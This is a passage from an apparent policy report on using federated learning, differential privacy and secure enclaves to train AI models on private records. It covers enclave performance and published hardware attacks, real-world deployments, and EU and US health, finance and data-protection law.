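Protection would slow the training of a mid-sized model only modestly. Training a model with 41 billion weights on the 80 billion tokens of notes from NYU Langone Health would take about $6 \times 41\text{ billion} \times 80\text{ billion} \approx 2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If the speeds that Asad and Grunseid report are per chip, one server could do this in about 52 days with protection, compared with 45 without it.

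### Beyond one server

Eight chips is very few for a frontier developer. Google used 2,048 chips to train VaultGemma, which has only a billion weights. The eight B200s in a server have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. The weights of a trillion-weight model take up 2 terabytes, and training needs several times that much memory. Such a model has to be split across servers, which must then exchange data at every training step.

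Protected chips are bad at sending data between servers. Normally a graphics chip can send data straight to the network, but NVIDIA's protected mode blocks that route, so the data has to go through both servers' processors and be encrypted along the way. Asad and Grunseid found that copying data between a processor and a graphics chip was 15 to 19 times slower with protection on. They didn't measure training across servers, but Lee and colleagues expect the processors' encryption to be the main bottleneck there.

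Servers could exchange updates every few hundred steps, as in federated training, but this would help only if each server could hold the whole model. A more promising fix is a new standard called TDISP, which would let graphics chips and network cards join the enclave directly. The system that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet have the hardware and drivers for this.

### Attacks on enclaves

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that require physical access to the server: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The first two worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, published in October, works on newer Intel and AMD servers, with equipment that costs under $1,000. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), it takes about three minutes and also requires control of the operating system.

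SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reported that TEE.fail exposed the keys that sign attestation reports. Because NVIDIA's protection relies on the processor's enclave, an attacker with those keys can run an AI job without protection while the hospital that owns the data receives a valid report. The hospital would then release its decryption key to a machine that anyone at the data center could read.

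Intel and AMD do not think they need to fix this flaw, because both consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel restated this position in its *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations.

In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google announced an attack called DDRop. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install a device built from $159 worth of parts (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). On Intel servers, the researchers read a protected machine's memory and made a malicious machine pass attestation as a trusted one. Intel offers a stronger memory setting that prevents the memory reading but not the forged attestation. The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing.

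Two attacks on AMD servers followed in November, and neither requires anyone to open the machine. Mior requires control of the server's software, including the BIOS that starts it, and a device such as a graphics card. It let researchers read and change a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation. Skyfall requires control only of the hypervisor, the software that manages the server's virtual machines, and it exposed a disk-encryption key in a test. AMD is fixing both. Its patches are dated August 12, and it planned to send server makers the full updates in November for Skyfall and December for Mior, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

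Physical attacks are a bigger problem for private training data than the vendors' position implies. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reasonably notes that well-guarded data centers are harder to attack this way, but the guards work for the operator, and the enclave is supposed to protect the data from the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues also point to rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by law enforcement.

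A hospital that distrusts the developer could insist on enclaves in a third company's data center, so that the developer's staff have no physical access to the machines. The hospital would then rely on that company's honesty as well as on the hardware.

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust any chip maker. But at the upper end of GAO's estimate, it would slow computation a millionfold, so a one-day training job would take about 2,700 years. The same job would take 27 hours in an enclave that slows training by 13%.

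### What comes out of the enclave

An enclave hides the data from the people who run the computer, but it doesn't stop the trained model from revealing what it learned to its users. If Ronaghi and colleagues had trained their model on patient notes inside a perfect enclave, it would have copied passages from those notes just as often.

The hospital could require the training program to use differential privacy. The enclave's attestation lets the hospital confirm that the approved program ran with the agreed noise and epsilon. But the enclave doesn't reduce the damage that the noise does to the model.

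The hospital could instead set rules about what leaves the enclave. The strictest rule would keep the weights inside and let approved users send a limited number of questions. This could work for a diagnostic tool that a few hundred doctors use, but not for a general model with hundreds of millions of users, any of whom might try to extract the notes.

Under a looser rule, the program would test the model for passages copied from its training data, as Google did with VaultGemma, and withhold the weights if it found too many. This test would still miss a diagnosis that the model reveals in different words.

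### Whether enclaves will reach frontier scale first

Enclaves are the most likely of the three technologies to reach frontier scale. They don't reduce model quality as differential privacy does, or expose the developer's weights as federated learning does. The main obstacle to using them across thousands of chips is slow communication between servers, which better hardware could fix.

Developers have their own reason to want that hardware, since an enclave can protect a model's weights from theft as well as keep a customer's data private. Enclaves might therefore become standard in large data centers even without demand from hospitals.

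Enclaves would help most with data whose owners mainly fear that the developer's staff or a cloud company will read their files. An engineering firm might accept an enclave and a test for whether the model copies its training text to protect its designs. A hospital would probably also need differential privacy to protect its patients, and that would make the model worse.

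## Where privacy technologies have been adopted so far

Organizations already use federated learning, differential privacy and enclaves on a large scale, mostly to improve small models, publish statistics and run finished models on sensitive data. None of the main deployments has given a frontier developer private records for training a general model, and hardly any were meant to.

### From invention to large-scale use

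| Technology | Invented | First large deployment | First large deployment in AI | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | About 2016 | Google's phone keyboard, trials from 2017 | The same | Phone keyboards, drug discovery, medical imaging research |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | Usage statistics from Google's Chrome browser, 2014 | Google's phone keyboard, 2022 | Phone keyboards, official statistics |
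| Enclaves | Early 2000s | Fingerprint unlocking on iPhones, 2013 | Apple's Private Cloud Compute, 2024 | Running finished models on private prompts |

Federated learning spread fastest. Google's researchers designed it for phones, and the company controlled both the keyboard app and the servers, so it didn't have to negotiate with other organizations. Differential privacy took 16 years to go from a mathematical definition to an AI product with a formal guarantee. Enclaves were common in phones long before anyone could run a large AI model inside one.

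### Google's keyboard

Google's keyboard, Gboard, uses small language models to predict the next word and correct mistakes. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trains these models with federated learning. In each round, hundreds or thousands of available phones train the model on what their owners have typed.

In 2022 Google gave Gboard's Spanish language model a formal privacy guarantee with an epsilon of 8.9. It was the first neural network trained directly on user data that a company had put into a product with such a guarantee. By February 2024 Google had more than 30 such models in over 15 countries, with epsilons from 0.994 to 13.69, according to *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024). Every Gboard language model that learns from user data now does so with federated learning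 and differential privacy. The guarantee covers everything one person contributes, whereas VaultGemma's covers only a single sequence.

Google needed at least 12 million phones to train Gboard's Brazilian Portuguese model with a strong differential privacy guarantee (an epsilon of 0.994). Each of the 2,000 training rounds used at least 12,000 phones, and each phone could take part at most twice. Gboard's private models worked about as well as earlier ones without differential privacy, or clearly better than the older systems they replaced.

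The models are also tiny. Zhang and colleagues describe language models with about 3 million weights, and a trillion-weight model would be more than 300,000 times as large. Small size is part of why the method works, because at the same batch size and noise multiplier, the total noise is about 18 times smaller for a Gboard model than for VaultGemma. In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Daly, Eichner and colleagues say that practical systems can reliably train only models with millions of weights.

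Google has found an indirect way to use typing data with larger models. In *Synthetic and federated* (2025), Xu and Zhang explain that a large model first writes artificial phone messages without access to real ones. Small models that Google has trained on users' typing with privacy protections then help identify the most realistic messages, which count for more in training a proofreading model.

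Of these deployments, this one comes closest to feeding private data into a large model, but the private data only changes how much weight each artificial example gets. So the proofreading model can learn which kinds of message are typical, but not facts that appear only in users' messages.

### The 2020 US Census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the answers of about 331 million people in the 2020 Census. It added random noise to the data before publishing statistics, so that nobody could work out a household's answers from the tables.

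The loss of accuracy was mostly in small places. If the noise typically moved a population count by five people, the error would be negligible in a city of 500,000 but 10% in a village of 50. Saubestre (2025), in *How to Protect Government Data with Privacy-Enhancing Technology*, cites this loss as an example of the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. The Census is probably the best-known use of differential privacy, but it produced public tables, which anyone could already use for training, while the detailed answers behind them remain closed.

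### Hospitals and drug companies

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes what was then the largest reported medical federation. In it, 71 sites on six continents, with data from 6,314 patients, trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and usually fatal brain tumor, on scans. The researchers scored the outlines from 0 to 1 by how well they overlapped with those of experts. For the part of the tumor that surgeons would remove, a model trained on 231 public cases scored 0.62. The federated model improved on that by 33% on the participants' own held-out patients, which implies a score of about 0.82. At hospitals that had not taken part in the training, the improvement was 27%.

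Most of the benefit came early, since a preliminary model trained on data from 2,471 patients at 35 sites did about as well on outside data as the final one. Pati and colleagues point out that the preliminary model's errors were already within the range of disagreement between human experts, so there may have been little left to gain on this task.

Drug companies extended federated learning to commercially secret data. In the MELLODDY project, which ran from 2019 to 2022, ten companies jointly trained models to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. Heyndrickx, Mervin and colleagues report in *MELLODDY* that the data covered more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion measurements. According to *Paper comment* (2023), a chemistry blog's review of the results, the companies trained the model's shared layers together, while each kept its final layers and experimental results private.

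All ten companies got better models, but *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a review article, calls the improvements modest. The project measured how much of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect one the federated model closed. If $b$ is the company's original score, $f$ the federated score and 1 a perfect score, the measure is

$$\frac{f - b}{1 - b}$$

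The average was about 4% for predicting whether a molecule would be active in a test and 2% for predicting the size of an effect. A company whose activity model scored 0.70 would therefore have risen to about 0.712. Gains were larger for predicting safety and how the body processes a drug. Adding more data kept helping, but by less and less.

MELLODDY is perhaps the closest large test of OpenMined's idea of separating common knowledge from each owner's knowledge. The common part added only a little to what each company could learn from its own archive, although companies with such large archives had less to gain than most. In *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026), Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, said that companies that contributed a lot of data gained less than those that contributed little. This gives the owners of the best data the least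 reason to join.

The project did inspire successors. Eli Lilly's TuneLab lets other companies use some of Lilly's models if they let Lilly train those models on their data through federated learning. More than 600 companies applied for access, and about 50 had received it by April 2026. Another project, FAITE, was running a pilot with five companies on antibodies and similar drugs. A third group plans to train OpenFold3 on companies' data without revealing the data. OpenFold3 is a public model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them.

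OpenFold3 could become the clearest case of private data being used, through privacy technology, to train a model that anyone can use, though it would still be a specialist model. Some MELLODDY participants now favor a simpler approach. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca told Amsen that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish it. AstraZeneca has joined a project that does this, partly because existing archives cover too narrow a range of molecules. If that approach works, federated learning will be less useful, and frontier developers can use the new data like any other public data.

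### Banks

Swift, the network that banks use to send international payment instructions, spent a year testing privacy technology against fraud with 13 banks. In one experiment, banks could check suspicious accounts with one another in real time. In another, a model trained with federated learning was twice as good at spotting known fraud as a model trained on one bank's data, according to Payment Expert's *Swift pilots AI fraud shield as banks look for united defence* (2025).

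The test used ten million artificial transactions. The result suggests that pooling helps, but it can't show how well the method detects fraud that the test's designers didn't think to include, or whether the banks' lawyers would approve the use of real customer records. Swift wants to demonstrate the effect on real fraud next.

Five banks in Singapore have begun combining real transaction data to identify scams, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026), though it isn't clear whether they use privacy technology. Banks have a strong reason to cooperate against scams because criminals move money between them and each bank sees only part of the trail, but they have no similar reason to help a frontier AI developer.

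### Services that run models inside enclaves

Since 2024, companies have quickly adopted enclaves to run trained models on private data. In 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends the request to Apple's servers, which are designed to delete it after answering and to prevent Apple's staff from reading it. In 2025 Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp, which lets its AI summarize unread messages without Meta being able to read them.

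The Canadian developer Cohere brought the same idea to business customers in September 2026. Its Model Vault service, which already gave each customer a separate copy of the company's models, can now run them in protected mode on Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips at no extra charge. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that each answer comes with an attestation report, and that Cohere plans to publish the software so that outsiders can check that it doesn't keep or leak data. It wasn't clear whether the system checks the hardware for every request or only at startup.

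Customers have been asking for this kind of proof. Kerner notes that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. A company that refuses to let a developer store its prompts might still use a service that can't read them.

But these services protect data while a model uses it and don't supply training data. If a law firm puts 10,000 contracts through Model Vault, Cohere can't train on them. Wider use of enclaves could even reduce what developers can train on, because a developer that moved consumer chats into enclaves built like Apple's would lose access to those chats. The same hardware could run a training program that the customer had approved, but none of the three companies offers that.

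Enclaves have also opened some hospital data to outside models, though only for testing. MedPerf, a project of the engineering consortium MLCommons, runs a developer's encrypted model on a hospital's encrypted data and returns only the scores. In Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontiers Workshop* (2026), Bennett Hillenbrand of MLCommons said that healthcare providers on several continents were interested in taking part because of the security guarantees. This is some of the best evidence that enclaves can change a data owner's mind, but letting a model be tested on data is a much smaller concession than letting it train on that data.

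### Why health data usually stays in central stores

Most large collections of health data don't use any of the three technologies as their main protection. Epic's Cosmos, for example, holds de-identified records in one place. The NHS in England trained its Foresight model on de-identified records inside a controlled research environment, where approved researchers work on the data and can take out only results that the custodian allows.

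One practical reason for this is that medical records contain errors, which researchers need to see the records to find and fix. Pati and colleagues discovered only after training that one hospital in their federation had mislabeled its scans, when they noticed its unusually low scores. Encryption makes such errors even harder to find, because analysts can't read the data.

A central store also lets researchers link a patient's records from several hospitals, and once built, it can serve thousands of studies. A federation needs computers, staff and a common data format at every site, and often new software for each model. Ethics committees and hospital lawyers are also more familiar with contracts, de-identification and locked rooms than with epsilon.

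ICPSR, a large social-science archive at the University of Michigan, combines contracts with physical restrictions. Researchers first sign an agreement not to identify anyone, pass the data on or use it for anything but research. For more sensitive data, their university has to sign too. The strictest level is a room in Ann Arbor where researchers can bring only a pencil and paper. Libby Hemphill, who works at the archive, told the Future of Privacy Forum's workshop that contracts are among the most effective privacy technologies, although the simplest click-through agreements are hard to enforce.

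These arrangements suit academics but almost completely exclude frontier developers. A developer wants to copy the data into its own training run, which the usual agreements forbid, and sell access to the resulting model, which they often forbid too. ICPSR doesn't even let researchers send sensitive data to a commercial AI service for analysis, because it considers that passing on people's data without permission. A developer would therefore have to persuade these institutions to replace a system that already works for them.

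### What official reviews blame for slow adoption

Government agencies and policy groups broadly agree on the obstacles to adoption. In its May 2026 briefing, GAO described the technologies as largely mature but unevenly used because of a lack of federal guidance, high costs and a shortage of people with the right skills. Saubestre, who studied government agencies for the think tank New America, adds that many decision-makers don't know what the tools can do, and that the tools are often hard to configure.

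Buyers are cautious because the law rarely specifies which technologies are acceptable. The EU's data protection law, for example, requires "appropriate" safeguards but doesn't specify which privacy technologies qualify. A hospital could spend heavily on a federated system and still not know whether a regulator would approve it.

Weak incentives may be the main obstacle to adoption. Saubestre points out that organizations find it hard to justify the cost when privacy doesn't bring in revenue. In 2023, when most projects were small and narrow, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported similar findings, according to PPC Land's *New privacy tech could reshape digital marketing data use*. The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) still warned that the tools "are not silver bullets" and suggested that governments could help build a market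 for them through guidance, research funding and supervised trials.

Even Google often recommends something simpler than advanced privacy technologies. In *Google's Approach to Protecting Privacy in the Age of AI*, Amin, Critides and colleagues conclude that, for a team personalizing a model for each user, putting the user's data in the prompt is "by far the cheapest" choice because it involves no training. For a model trained on public text that contains personal details, they suggest that filtering out those details may be more practical than differential privacy. These are examples, not company policy, but Google has the expertise to use the more advanced methods and still sees good reasons not to.

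These barriers would affect a frontier developer differently from a city government. OpenAI or Google can afford the engineers and chips, and could also pay a hospital's share of the cost. AI coding agents should make specialist programming cheaper too, so money and skill are the obstacles most likely to shrink. Unclear law and weak incentives are harder for a developer to remove because they depend on regulators and data owners.

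### How often adoption produced training data

Gboard, the Census, the tumor federation, MELLODDY, Swift's trial and the three enclave services are eight prominent deployments of privacy technology. None produced training data that a frontier developer could use for a general model. Google, a frontier developer, does learn from private typing through Gboard, but it uses what it learns for typing features.

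Two other cases come close, but the US weapons laboratories did not release the model they trained jointly, and Google did not use a private archive to train VaultGemma.

None of the eight projects was trying to improve a general model, and only Gboard, the tumor federation and MELLODDY trained models on private data. The record suggests that organizations haven't wanted to use privacy technology for this purpose, or haven't thought it worthwhile, but it is little evidence of how often a serious attempt would succeed. These are also well-known cases, so the list could be missing a confidential deal that let a developer train on a company's files in an enclave.

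### Whether the past is a fair guide

Projects that need several institutions to agree will probably be as slow as past ones. The ten companies in MELLODDY shared a clear commercial interest and still took three years. Nearly four years after MELLODDY ended, FAITE was at the pilot stage. The banks in Swift's project spent a year working with artificial data. If a group of hospitals signed up with a frontier developer in 2027 and moved at MELLODDY's pace, they would finish in 2030. Better chips would do little to speed up the contracts, ethics reviews and arguments over who benefits.

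Past adoption is less useful for predicting the adoption of enclaves. Apple, Meta and Cohere all launched or announced enclave-based services within about two and a half years, once the hardware could run large models. Google researchers also want federated learning to rely more on enclaves in data centers, partly because phones can't train large models. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes how Google already uses secure server hardware to help find new words that people type.

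Developers' motives could also change. For most of the past decade, they could improve their models by collecting more public text, so they had little reason to pay for access to protected records. They will have a much stronger reason if public text runs short, as Epoch AI expects, and generated data and practice don't make up the difference. A developer that already runs customers' prompts in enclaves could then offer a few willing companies an approved training program on similar hardware, without waiting for the whole industry to agree. That could happen in a year or two. Expanding to thousands of companies would still depend on data owners, who so far have mostly used these technologies to keep developers from learning anything from their data.

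## What health, finance and data protection law allows

A hospital or bank that wants to share its records may have no legal right to, because the law limits what it can do with details that people gave it for treatment or payments. Federated learning trains a model without moving the records, but that doesn't always avoid these limits. European law regulates almost any use of personal data, so a hospital that trains a model on its own computers still needs a legal justification. The main US health privacy law also covers internal use. The main US financial privacy law is more permissive because it mostly restricts disclosure.

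### Training on records that stay where they are

Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, an organization needs one of six legal bases to do anything with information about an identifiable person. They include the person's consent and a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights don't override. The organization must also use the data only for the purpose for which it collected them, or a compatible one.

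*Federated Learning* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, confirms that these rules apply to training that leaves data in place. Each site must have a valid legal basis, tell people what it is doing, and use no more data than necessary. The paper also notes that federated learning does not change how much data each site uses.

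A developer may share the legal responsibility even if it never sees a record. In a 2018 case about Facebook fan pages, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organization can be jointly responsible for processing personal data it has no access to. A developer that chose the model, the purpose and the training program for ten hospitals could also be jointly responsible.

Asking everyone in a ten-year archive for consent is rarely practical, so developers prefer to rely on legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, accepted this as a possible basis for training in its Opinion 28/2024, as Varytimidou explains in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*. The developer has to name a lawful interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against those of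 the people concerned.

Privacy technology helps with the weighing of interests, because people have less to fear if nobody can see their data during training. It also helps a company argue that training is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, since the GDPR lists encryption among the safeguards that support compatibility. But it doesn't show that the data is necessary. A developer that could do as well with synthetic transactions would struggle to justify using real ones.

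The GDPR gives health data extra protection by banning its use unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one. For training, the most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and scientific research that EU or national law provides for. The ban also covers data that reveals, for example, religion, sexual orientation or trade union membership. The EDPB (2024) cites a ruling that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set. Years of office email will almost certainly mention somebody's illness, so the health rules can affect archives unrelated to medicine.

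### When a model counts as personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so developers benefit if their finished models count as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because training can leave personal details "absorbed" in the weights and someone may be able to extract them. Regulators have to judge each model individually. Some models are not anonymous by design, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice.

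A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it and the chance of obtaining such data through ordinary questions are both insignificant (Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*). The model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained on family-medicine notes would clearly fail, since it copied passages from patients' records. Differential privacy is the most direct way to meet the standard, but a guarantee like VaultGemma's, which covers a single sequence, would be weak evidence of anonymity for patients whose notes fill dozens of sequences.

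Whether a model is anonymous matters because a regulator can order a developer to delete one that it trained unlawfully. If the model is anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect its later use, according to slides from the EDPB (2025). The developer could still face a penalty for the training, because anonymity doesn't supply the missing legal basis.

The weight updates in federated learning raise the same issue earlier in the process. The EDPS asks whether anyone could extract information about an individual from the updates that sites exchange. It thinks attackers could reconstruct only a fraction of the training data, and often none, but tells organizations not to assume updates are anonymous. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit advises organizations that find a risk of extraction to combine federated learning with other privacy technologies (*Data protection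 considerations for implementing federated learning*, 2024). Secure aggregation and added noise are the obvious options.

### Coded records and the SRB ruling

A hospital could replace names with codes and send the records to a developer that doesn't have the key. European lawyers call this pseudonymization. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice considered whether data coded this way is still personal data.

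The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It gave some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with code numbers in place of names. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, but the Court of Justice of the EU (2025) set that judgment aside.

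The EU Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder can reasonably identify the people in it (Inside Privacy, *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*). But the duty to inform people depends on what the organization that collected the data knew at the time (Clifford Chance, *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025)). The SRB could identify the people who commented, so it should have told them who would receive their comments.

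A hospital in the same position would have to tell patients about the developer, even if the notes were anonymous from the developer's point of view. That is feasible for new patients but awkward for a twenty-year archive. A frontier developer may also struggle to argue that it can't identify anyone, because it holds a copy of much of the public web and has software that is good at matching texts. Training in an enclave would strengthen its argument, since its staff couldn't read the notes, but the ruling didn't address that.

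### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part that postpones AI Act deadlines became law in July 2026. The part that amends the GDPR is still under negotiation, so it hasn't yet changed the rules for training on personal data.

The Commission wanted to write relative identifiability into the definition of personal data. It also proposed an Article 88c, which would let developers rely on legitimate interest to train AI (Loyens & Loeff, *The Digital Omnibus*). The member states first resisted, then rejected the article in their April 2026 draft (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*). The law firm Noerr complained in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* that a mention in the law's explanatory preamble was a poor substitute for the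 article.

On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted a position that restores the idea as Article 88bis. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that.

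Critics disagree about how much Article 88bis would allow. The privacy group noyb calls it a "digital expropriation" under which AI companies' interests would automatically prevail (noyb's *AI* (2026)). On Cornelißen's narrower reading in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who could still object. But objecting after training may achieve little, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a finished model (ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*).

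On either reading, the article would mostly help companies that already hold large amounts of ordinary personal data, such as old chats and social media posts. They could train on it with more legal certainty and without any privacy technology.

The Council's exception for sensitive data would do almost nothing to make hospital archives available for training. It covers only traces that end up in a training set by accident, whereas patient notes are sensitive throughout and would be collected deliberately. A developer that finds accidental traces must delete them or, if that isn't technically possible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

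Under a new rule, Article 25a, coded data would not count as personal for a third party that can't identify the people in it. But a company processing data on someone else's behalf would always remain under the GDPR. A developer running a training job on a hospital's instructions would therefore still be covered, however well the enclave hid the notes.

### The European Health Data Space

Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space, requires hospitals and other holders to make many kinds of health data available for research and other approved purposes. This sharing doesn't depend on patients' consent, as de Barros (2024) noted in *The European Health Data Space*, though patients can opt out.

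Any person or company can apply, including a commercial AI developer. The process works roughly as follows:

1. The applicant asks a health data access body, a public authority in each country, for a permit and states the purpose.
2. The body checks the purpose against the lists of permitted and banned uses.
3. It collects the data from the holders. Applicants get anonymous data by default, and coded records only if they show that anonymous data won't do.
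4. The applicant works on the data in a secure processing environment run under the authority's rules.
5. Only non-personal results can leave.

Permitted purposes include research in the health or care sectors, which covers training and testing algorithms (McCann FitzGerald's *EHDS Regulation*). Banned purposes include marketing and decisions that harm people, such as raising someone's insurance premium. Guidance from the preparatory project TEHDAS2 covers cases where trade secrets or intellectual property limit what a data holder must provide.

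The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but most of it applies later, on dates listed by SPMS (2025), the digital agency of Portugal's health service. The Commission has until March 2027 to set detailed requirements, including those for the secure environments. Reuse of most data starts in March 2029, and of some categories, such as genetic data, in March 2031. Countries outside the EU can apply to join the network from March 2035.

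This removes much of the legal difficulty for a developer that wants to build a diagnostic model, because the regulation requires the hospital to provide the data and makes an exception to the ban on using it. The developer still needs its own legal basis under the GDPR, most likely legitimate interest.

A general model fits much less well, because the permit is for a stated health purpose and the same chatbot would also write advertisements and help insurers. The weights would have to leave the secure environment before millions of people could use them, so an access body would have to accept that they contain no personal data. That means meeting the EDPB's two tests, which would probably require differential privacy. The environment would also need enough chips to train the model.

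The network is federated across countries, but this doesn't determine how federated learning will work within it. Jacquemin (2025) examined a project that uses the method to study cancer in young adults and described the legal and ethical implications as still uncertain.

### Why the NHS paused Foresight

Foresight, an AI project in England, protected its data well but didn't settle who had to approve the project. The model predicts a patient's next medical event from earlier ones. In May 2025 the British Heart Foundation announced, in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, that researchers at University College London and King's College London were training it on de-identified records of 57 million people.

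The project took strong precautions. The researchers trained their model inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment. They started from Meta's published Llama 2 model, and Meta had no access to the records (Ball, 2025, in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*). As a result, neither the patients' data nor the trained model had to go to an AI company.

The objection came from family doctors, who are legally responsible for their practices' records and had supplied the data for research on Covid-19. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known that NHS England was using the data to train a model (Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). The committee wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful (Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project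 paused over patient data concerns*). It also called for a pause and asked NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator (RCGP, 2025).

The researchers believed that pandemic exemptions still covered them because they were using Foresight only for questions related to Covid-19. But nobody had put the project to a doctors' advisory board before the researchers got the data, according to ICT&health's *Foresight*. NHS England paused the project in early June 2025, and its page *Foresight AI case study* lists it as paused.

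The pause doesn't prove that the training was illegal, and the researchers may have been right about the exemptions. But no privacy technology could have resolved the dispute, because even with federated learning and differential privacy, the doctors could have objected that they had supplied the data for something else. Keeping the records with the practices might have helped, because nobody could have started the training without asking the practices.

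### Health records in the United States

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them. They don't need patients' permission to use identifiable records for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which roughly means running and improving their own services. A hospital could probably train a model to predict its own readmissions under this rule. Training a company's general model would be much harder to justify as operations, even on the hospital's own machines. Using records for research requires each patient's written authorization or a waiver from a review board.

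The simpler way out is de-identification, because HIPAA no longer applies to de-identified records. Hospitals can choose between two routes:

- Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, phone numbers and exact dates, and must not know of any way to identify someone from what is left.
- Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert concludes, and documents, that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is very small.

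After either step the hospital can license or sell the data to a developer without asking patients. That makes US law much more permissive than the GDPR, and it lets private health data reach developers without federated learning or enclaves. One drawback is lower data quality. Safe Harbor removes the exact dates that show whether a symptom came before or after a drug, and removing every identifier from millions of free-text notes is difficult. Experts can allow more detail, and can consider who will receive the data and under what controls. An expert could therefore approve records for training in an enclave that would be too risky to send as a file.

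If a hospital doesn't de-identify its records, HIPAA bars it from accepting payment for them unless each patient authorizes it. The rule covers payment for access as well as for copies. Without that authorization, a hospital that shares records for research can charge only what it costs to prepare and send them. The royalties that Trask and Strahm propose might therefore count as selling patient records if a hospital earned money each time its section of a model answered a question and the answers could reveal identifiable details. Better output privacy would reduce that risk.

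Some states go further than HIPAA. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that HIPAA misses, such as data from a fitness app, and requires companies to get a person's signed authorization before selling it. California requires contracts to sell or license de-identified patient data to forbid the recipient from re-identifying anyone. Most general privacy laws in other states exempt data that HIPAA covers.

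### Bank records

In the United States, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires a bank to tell customers before it shares their personal financial information with unrelated companies, and to let them opt out. The act has exceptions for purposes such as preventing fraud, which is one reason banks can pool data to fight scams. A company that receives customer data under an exception can't reuse it freely, so a developer that helped detect fraud could not simply keep the records to train a general model.

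These privacy rules cover disclosure, and a bank that trains a model on its own computers discloses nothing until it sends something out. Federated learning therefore changes the legal position here more than under HIPAA or the GDPR. The bank would need to show that its weight updates don't reveal customers' details, and could use secure aggregation and added noise to do so. The Act's rules also don't treat data without personal identifiers as personal financial information, so removing identifiers can take data outside the rules, much as de-identification does in health care.

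States can be stricter here too. California requires a customer's written consent before a bank shares personal information with most unrelated companies. In the EU, the GDPR treats payment records as ordinary personal data, but a payment to a fertility clinic or a church may reveal information about health or religion, which gets stronger protection.

### Company files

Internal company documents raise fewer privacy problems than hospital notes, but they are subject to agreements with other businesses. A law firm's files belong partly to its clients, and an engineering firm's designs may be covered by a nondisclosure agreement. If the agreement forbids only disclosure, training in an enclave might comply. If it limits use to a particular project, training would breach it even if nobody read the files. To supply its archive, a company would have to check thousands of contracts, though AI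 tools could do much of the reading.

Trade secret law protects information only as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Encrypting a chemical formula and training on it in an enclave would be good evidence of such steps. Releasing a model that can reproduce the formula could permanently end the protection, because other people can usually use a secret once it is public. Manufacturers therefore have as much reason as clinics to limit what a model memorizes.

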